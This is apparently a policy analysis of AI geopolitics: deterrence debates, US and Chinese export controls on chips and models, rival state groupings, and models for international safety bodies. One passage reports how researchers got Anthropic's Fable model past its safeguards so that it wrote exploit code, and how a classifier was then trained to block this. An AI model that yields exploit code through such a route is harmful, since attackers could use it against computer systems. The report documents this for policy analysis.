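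In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat of strikes behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, since intelligence about the other's progress would be poor and there is no obvious threshold. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

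Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. But everyone can see a blackout. Vague limits are much riskier when neither side can see whether the other has crossed them, and an intelligence recursion would happen on a company's own servers, so a rival might mistake ordinary research for the start of one.

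Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the state down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply is reasonable, but the effect they describe is much weaker than the deterrence expected from mutual assured destruction.

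In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. David Abecassis worries instead that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that it would take months to years.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that under this kind of deterrence, AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals but not enough to keep out a rival state. No lab could confidently aim for that level. The security dilemma also applies here, because a lab that improved its security to protect the public could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

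Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, and they are partly right. A state that believed a rival was about to dominate it would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a doctrine. The remaining dispute is whether announcing the threat in advance would make states more careful or more nervous. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence and makes its society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

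### How much a lead is worth

The argument that concentration would lead to rivalry is much weaker if a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage. Fearon, whose theory of war others have used to predict conflict over superintelligence, argued in 2025 that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and it would depend on thousands of parts and steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle a bomb into a port. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population but is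 quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

China has a much larger nuclear force than North Korea, so in the example of the shared resource, its chance of protecting what it most values would probably never fall close to 10%. It would therefore have less reason to attack an American AI project. Fearon's two positions are consistent because his theory describes what may happen if power shifts suddenly, and he doubts that AI will shift it enough.

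Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion. China could be safe from conquest and still lose markets, allies or a naval clash near Taiwan. He also accepts that states might start a costly nuclear build-up if AI seemed to threaten their ability to retaliate. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of an AI-assisted first strike could provoke an attack.

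Slow adoption could reduce a lead further. An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but a country still has to build factories, train crews and resolve disputes between the branches of its armed forces. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one side every advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. In the long run, a country's success depends on its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse, so a country that lost the race to the best model could still come out ahead.

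An advantage that grows gradually is much easier to bargain over, as the comparison between a fall to 45% and a fall to 40% showed. But several small steps can add up to a large shift, and a state that expects them may act before the last one.

### The case for one clear leader

Some people would go further and say that concentration makes the world safer. A leader with no close rival can be careful without falling behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big enough lead allows complete safety. Amodei's case for a slowdown relies on similar reasoning. A handful of companies under one legal system can also agree on a pause far more easily than dozens in ten countries.

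A national lead doesn't give each company room to slow down, because OpenAI's nearest competitor may be Anthropic, not DeepSeek. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. By then, outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thought better testing explained part of the change and competition the rest. An American lead over China gives the country time to be cautious, but something else, such as a law or a binding agreement, has to make the companies use it.

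Spreading frontier capability more widely would add competitors to the race. In the model with unknown capabilities and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. It would also add to Fearon's main worry. He expects AI to help small groups build biological and chemical weapons, and with more developers, dangerous models could leak from more places. These are good reasons not to hand out frontier models, but much weaker reasons to keep other countries out of a standards body, because helping to write a test for Hindi doesn't make an Indian developer a competitor for superintelligence.

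Talk of a race can also help to start one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

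*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a racing state as one that avoids any rule that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. If each side does this because it thinks the other already has, each will soon give the other evidence that it was right. Mazarr says that most reports of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. If those reports are accurate, American officials who speak of a race to superintelligence may be giving China a reason to join a race it hasn't entered.

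### Observations that would favour each side

The two cases make different predictions about how states and companies will behave.

| What to watch | Favours the view that concentration causes rivalry | Favours the view that concentration is harmless or stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| China's response when the American lead grows | It speeds up its frontier projects or cuts cooperation on safety | It accepts the gap and concentrates on putting AI to use |
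| What American developers do with a lead | They release models sooner and test them less | They spend some of the lead on testing |
| Military use of new models | A better model changes the balance of forces within months | Armed forces take years to make use of it |
| Friendly countries without frontier models | They build alternatives after each American restriction | They go on relying on American suppliers |
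| Attacks on AI projects | A state damages a rival's project to stop it pulling ahead | States spy on each other's projects but leave them running |

Heavy Chinese spending on chips is weak evidence of rivalry. It could be a response to the American lead, but a country might also spend that much because AI is profitable. Timing is more informative. A programme that began soon after an American restriction is better evidence than one that officials had planned for years. But if China became less cooperative on AI in the same month as a dispute over Taiwan, the dispute alone might explain the change.

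Comparing China with America's allies would help separate the effect of concentration from that of hostility. Japan and Britain have even less of the world's AI compute than China does. If they respond to the American lead by looking for other suppliers, that supports the argument about chokepoints. But if only China treats the lead as a military threat, hostility between the American and Chinese governments explains more of the danger than the location of the data centres.

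## Access controls and rival alliances

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, nine months before the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) existed. By the end of 2026 both governments had shifted their restrictions from chips to AI models, and each led its own group of states. This looks like a security dilemma, but whether it is one depends as much on the reason for each step as on the order, because governments also restrict technology when they fear hackers or want to protect an industry.

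### How the American chip controls work

A company that wants to export a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. For the most powerful chips, its default is to refuse. BIS says the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

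The main TPP thresholds are 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. A chip that reaches 4,800 faces the strictest controls. Weaker chips can also need a licence if they have a high performance density (TPP divided by chip area). Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

The first version of the rules also took account of how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia legally avoided the restrictions by making the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). BIS extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023.

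The United States then loosened the controls. Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and its shipments to China can't exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China carry a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved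 H200 shipments to China* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, this time for computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already rent this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

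Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about two years to complete a run of that size. The limit is therefore high enough for ordinary business use but too low for training a frontier model.

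| Transaction | American rule in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class and weaker controlled chips, exported from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with a cap on volume |
| Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's B200 and B300, to China | Presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting rules |
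| Advanced chips to a data centre abroad that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required, with case-by-case review |

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have made China's shortage of computing power worse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its main problem is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Feith writes in *AI American Dream* that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute.

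Chinese companies are nevertheless buying many more Chinese chips. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in the first half of 2026, to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Baptista and Pan's Reuters article, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. These figures overstate Huawei's position, though, because they count weak and strong chips equally.

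Washington caused only part of this shift. Beijing was promoting home-made chips in its industrial plans years before 2022, and it requires companies to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. In July 2026 it decided to let them buy a limited number of H200s. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts described this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. The American controls had shielded Chinese chipmakers from competition, and Beijing kept them shielded after Washington partly reopened the market.

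Researchers disagree about how long the shortage will last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little past or present evidence that export controls hold a technology back for long, and notes that Chinese companies already make an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. However, spending and patents measure effort rather than output, which is what Huawei lacks.

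The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Both sides could be right about different periods, since Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030. They mainly disagree about whether anything important will be decided in the next few years.

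The controls have had less visible effect on models. Chinese developers have around a tenth of the world's compute but have stayed about half a year behind American ones, helped by smuggled and rented chips and more efficient designs. They might have caught up without the controls, but nobody can measure that. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained.

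### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In spring 2026 the American government began to control access to models as well as chips. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, although the White House had no specific legal power to insist. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release.

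A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was intended for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

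Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent legal process. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this small, companies could hardly release anything new.

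The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable gave little protection against this technique, because an attacker could do the same thing with a Chinese model.

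The government has given a much shorter account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said other departments hadn't reviewed the letter because the law didn't require it. Outsiders don't have the evaluation, so they have to rely mainly on Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product. Anthropic says staff at the government's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

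The legal basis was also new. Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there was no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

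Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is hard to treat access to Fable as a transfer of the technology, because users send prompts and get replies but never see the model's weights. The Commerce Department could answer that a determined user can copy much of what the model can do through distillation. On 23 June an American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

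On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of approved American organisations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after his letter. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and faster warnings about weaknesses. Lutnick said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

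The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The government had also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Companies therefore face strong pressure to take part in the testing process of 2 June, although it is legally voluntary.

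### The reaction of allies

The order cut off American allies as abruptly as it did China. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to applying them to Europe. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, according to Euronews (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that some allies also lost a tool for defending their computer systems. When Mythos returned, American organisations got it first.

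Within three days of the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for more European autonomy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some experts wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy.

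The search for other suppliers began before the June order. Canada and Germany had formed a technology alliance in February, and in April Cohere had announced a deal to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha. The order strengthened the case for these projects. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said it had woken everyone up to the "structural risk" of depending on one supplier, Nolan reported. If the argument about chokepoints is right, friendly countries will look for other suppliers, as Canada and Germany did.

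### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. It would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Many of the additions concern AI, ranging from frontier models and chip design to technology for China's minority languages. The ministry allowed a month for comments, according to ChinaTalk.

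The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register any new export of the 40 technologies beforehand, and must also register exports it has already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it to a foreigner or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases later.

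The rule on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed the deal in December 2025, but Chinese officials later made it reverse the purchase after a security review. Under the new rules, a company like Manus would need an export licence and would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even after moving abroad.

For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, design details and training methods of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

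- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has a "global leading" level of capability, which means a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking.

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and the largest training runs would have to grow fivefold to do so. Only four had met the second, including Kimi K3. The third is by far the broadest, because the rankings can cover safety, training efficiency or usage, as well as overall performance. A cheap, popular model could therefore need a licence even if it was far less capable than frontier models.

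Under the draft, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot would need the government's permission to publish the weights of its best models. If the government refused, the company might still sell foreigners access through its own servers, as American labs do, but a buyer in Bengaluru could no longer run a copy that no one else could switch off.

The draft is meant to control open models, but it doesn't cover technology that is already public, so anyone who has downloaded an older model can keep it. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release new models before the rules become final. The number of open models could therefore rise in the short term.

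It is also unclear whether publishing weights triggers the interim registration. The listed cases mostly involve a buyer, a licence or a new owner, and a free download has none of these. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases. A cautious company would probably ask the ministry first.

In October 2026, China proposed to control model weights at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same one the Biden administration had used. Chinese officials said they had consulted international practice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

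### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States also formed a group of states, Pax Silica, in December 2025, and China formed its own, WAICO, in July 2026. The two groups overlap less than headlines about rival AI blocs suggest.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and several partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 29 states, with China as host and main sponsor |
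| Members | Mostly American allies and partners with a place in the chip supply chain; India joined in February 2026 | A reported 38 states, many of them developing countries, including Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan |
| Purpose | To secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI | To spread access to AI and give developing countries a part in its governance |
| Powers | Coordination between governments, which act through their own laws | An intergovernmental organisation with a base in Shanghai, but no known power to penalise AI developers |
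| Benefits | Closer ties to American technology and investment, with no guaranteed access to models | A seat in discussions and possible access to Chinese technology, on terms that are still unclear |

Pax Silica concerns hardware supply, and it suits countries that make some part of the hardware. WAICO has more to offer a country that makes none. A government could sensibly want to belong to both, just as it can belong to a military alliance and a development bank.

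Neither group controls a frontier developer directly. The United States restricts chips and models through BIS, and China regulates its companies through its own ministries. The groups have more effect on how easily those controls spread to other countries. If Pax Silica's members adopted the American restrictions as their own, China would find it much harder to buy chips or chipmaking equipment through third countries.

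Pax Silica moved toward access controls in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, in which participating governments promised to protect sensitive technology. This goes further than securing supplies, since protecting a technology usually means denying it to someone. The declaration's effect will depend on what each government changes in its own export laws.

WAICO reportedly grew from 29 members to 38. This shows that it appeals to more than China's closest partners, but not that the new members have taken China's side. A poor country gives up little by joining and may receive training or equipment. The number of new members that vote with China and the number that refuse American technology would be better measures of their loyalties than the membership total.

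The United States has reportedly written to 35 countries asking them to choose between the American and Chinese sides. If the report is accurate, the letter is the clearest sign that Washington regards the two groups as rivals. It also suggests that many countries hadn't yet chosen. Countries with few AI resources have good reason to delay, because by choosing they would lose one supplier with no guarantee of keeping the other.

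American policy doesn't reward membership consistently either. At least three of the five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) belong to WAICO, but another, Singapore, was one of Pax Silica's first members. BIS says it chose all five because they carry a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates, also a Pax Silica member, has had favourable treatment since July, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Washington seems to care more about whether it trusts a country to track its chips than about which group the country has joined.

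### Which steps were responses to concentration

Theories of rivalry predict that other states will react to one country's lead by racing, obstructing it or forming alliances. Some steps since 2022 fit these predictions better than others.

| Step | What came before it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, 2022 | Long disputes over trade, technology and Taiwan | An existing rivalry, and a wish to preserve the American lead |
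| Chinese support for home-made chips | Industrial plans that predate the controls, then the controls themselves | Dependence on foreign chips |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Chinese restrictions on rare earths and magnets | Dependence on Chinese minerals, and competition over chips |
| Restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A report of a way round Fable's safeguards | Fear of hacking |
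| European and Canadian plans for their own AI | Earlier worries about dependence, then the June order | American control over access |
| WAICO, July 2026 | The absence of many developing countries from AI governance | China's search for influence, helped by the concentration of AI in two countries |
| Announcement 48, October 2026 | The sale of Manus and the June order | Protection of Chinese technology and state security |
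| American rule on rented computing, November 2026 | Widespread renting by Chinese companies | A gap in the chip controls |

Chips provide the best evidence that American concentration causes a reaction. Beijing has kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies want and need, even though this sets back their progress. It evidently prefers a weaker domestic supply to one that Washington can stop, even if that means not having the best AI next year.

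Pax Silica is also partly a response to the concentration of production in China. ChinaTalk describes China's export-control list as a collection of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give China leverage because it dominates their production. The United States and China each control chokepoints in supply chains that the other needs, and each has used some of them.

Announcement 48 is harder to classify. It came four months after the June order and shares a threshold with an American rule, so Chinese officials may have been copying or responding to Washington. But the sale of Manus had already shown them that a foreign company could acquire Chinese AI technology by buying the company that owned it. The draft also makes more sense for a country that thinks its models are worth protecting than for one that has fallen far behind, so it may reflect China's success in narrowing the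 gap more than fear of it.

Officials issued the June order because they feared what a new model could do in the wrong hands, not in response to foreign rivalry. They could act on that fear worldwide only because the model belonged to an American company. The concentration of AI development in the United States gave a safety decision international consequences, and countries that had no part in the decision then changed their plans.

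### Trade and talks between the two sides

The restrictions have risen and fallen without cutting trade to almost nothing, which doesn't fit an uncontrolled spiral between the two countries. The United States tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them in November. By July 2026 BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global.

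Trade continued throughout, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reported that American officials approved sales of more than 400,000 H200s to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Officials also seem to have checked some approved buyers poorly. The New York Times visited the registered address of one, New Matrix, and found an empty building. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American trade restrictions.

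Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed the halt on 17 November but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS had announced its new rule the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had campaigned hardest for sales to China, had lost his job as chief executive the previous week. Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips could also explain the halt. If the halt lasts, this part of the counter-evidence will be much weaker.

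Many governments also deal with both sides. India belongs to Pax Silica, while one of its leading developers rents out Chinese models. Malaysia belongs to WAICO, but shortly before the November rule its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Washington wants this kind of information from a country it suspects of letting chips through to China.

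The two governments also kept discussing AI despite each other's latest restrictions. They had opened an official dialogue on the subject in September. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the November rule came out just before Trump was due to meet Xi. The meeting went ahead, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, so the statement commits neither side to much.

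## Ways to bring in developers from more countries

Governments and companies have proposed several kinds of body that would let developers outside the United States help write AI safety rules. The proposals differ in who gets a seat, what the body can require, and whether the United States and China would accept it. Acceptance by both countries matters because their developers built 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, or 88%.

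| Design | Who gets a seat | What it can require | Would the United States and China accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small club of states that widens later | The founders, then other large economies | Standards that national regulators enforce | Both belong to such clubs in finance, but Washington opposes a global regulator for AI |
| A company pledge | Any company that signs | What the signatories promise | A Chinese company signed one in 2024, but none signed in 2026 |
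| A US-led forum of states | Countries and companies that follow its rules | Safety rules, in return for access to AI | China almost certainly wouldn't |
| A United Nations body | Every state | Nothing yet | China favours a UN role, and the United States rejects central control |
| An agreement between the United States and China | Two governments | Whatever they agree, so far mainly talks and incident reports | Both have started |
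| A G20 compact | Large economies, including China and India | Undecided | Perhaps, if it is voluntary |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Countries with a competent testing institute | Tests that each country already wants | Easier for allies than for rivals |

Every design has drawbacks. The clubs with enforceable standards started with few members, and the bodies with the most members have the least power to impose requirements on them.

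### How two financial clubs admitted China and India

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets in Switzerland, sets standards such as how much capital a bank should hold against losses. The central bank governors of ten countries founded it in December 1974 (Kang, 2010, *What is BCBS?*). At the start of 2009, 34 years later, its 13 member countries were all rich, and China and India had still not joined.

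The financial crisis of 2008 changed that. It had started in countries whose regulators sat on the committee, and world leaders turned to the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, for a response. The G20 called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. In March the Basel Committee (2009) invited China, India and five other countries. In a second announcement in June, the Basel Committee (2009) brought in the remaining G20 countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore, for a total of 27 members. The newcomers' central bank governors and heads of supervision also joined the governing body.

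The Basel Committee probably had motives besides fairness for expanding. *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20*, an article on Risk.net, suggested that the committee expanded partly because it didn't want to be left behind as the G20 gained influence over financial rules. China and India had no say in the committee's earlier standards, but they were members by the time it agreed on Basel III, its response to the financial crisis, in 2010.

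The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, admitted China and India separately, after examining each. China passed its first law against money laundering in late 2006 and issued detailed rules on 11 June 2007. FATF admitted China that month but said "much work remains to be done", according to Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007). China had proposed a programme to address the problems FATF had found.

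India took longer to join FATF. It became an observer in 2006, inspectors came in late 2009 to assess it against FATF's 49 recommendations, and FATF admitted it on 25 June 2010, according to India's Department of Economic Affairs. India promised to correct its remaining weaknesses in three stages, by June 2010, March 2011 and March 2012. Inspectors returned in April 2011 and confirmed that it had met the first two deadlines, TaxGuru reports.

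FATF thus admitted both countries before they fully complied, in return for a plan it could check. An AI body could do the same for Chinese developers, several of which publish too little about safety to meet the Frontier Model Forum's conditions. It could keep its publication requirement but admit DeepSeek before the company meets it, on a promise to publish its tests for biological weapon and cyberattack risks by a fixed date.

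### Why countries followed the financial standards

The Basel Committee and FATF cannot fine banks. The Basel Committee relies on its members to apply its standards through their own laws, and nearly every country has a banking regulator with the power to apply them. FATF publicly names countries whose weak controls may put the financial system at risk. Foreign banks treat business from a listed country with more suspicion, so governments have a strong reason to get off the list. In June 2010, FATF moved Angola, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Turkmenistan to a milder list after their governments committed in writing to fix specific faults.

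This history lies behind Tom Wheeler's argument that such standards work only when ignoring them has a price. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he adds that governments and civil society should help write any AI standard alongside the companies. (Wheeler says G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, which is 34 years too late, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.)

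The comparison with AI fails in several places. A bank can hardly do international business if other banks refuse to deal with it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish it without anyone's cooperation. The nearest equivalent to a financial blacklist would be cutting off a developer's access to chips and cloud computing. But the United States already restricts China's access to both on military grounds, so threatening to do so would add much less pressure. It could still offer to relax the controls in return for good safety practice, though it would be giving up what it regards as a military advantage.

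Banking standards are also easier to check than AI standards. A bank with $8 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8%, which a regulator can calculate from its accounts. Regulators argue about the risk weights, but AI has no comparable figure for how likely a model is to deceive its users. Few governments have an AI regulator with powers like a banking supervisor's.

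Admission could also be too slow. India took about four years to go from observer to full member of FATF. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so if an AI body took that long to admit a Chinese developer, its rules on misuse would be badly weakened for most of that time.

FATF got countries to comply without giving them representation. Angola and Ethiopia had to meet standards written by a group that did not include them. An AI body that could impose a real penalty would put developers in smaller countries in the same position unless it first gave them a say in its standards.

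### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies in different countries can make the same commitments without waiting for their governments to agree on a regulator. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Cohere, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but no Indian company.

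Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would explain which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The governments in Seoul agreed to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit, according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

The leading American labs then published safety policies, but left themselves room to relax them if competitors did. A draft of the Paris summit's statement that Transformer obtained didn't discuss thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final version.

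Zhipu's signature shows that a leading Chinese developer can join an international pledge alongside American competitors, and that Beijing didn't prevent it. But SemiAnalysis's study of safety disclosures, which included Zhipu, gives little sign that the pledge changed what the company publishes, and no organisation was responsible for checking compliance.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

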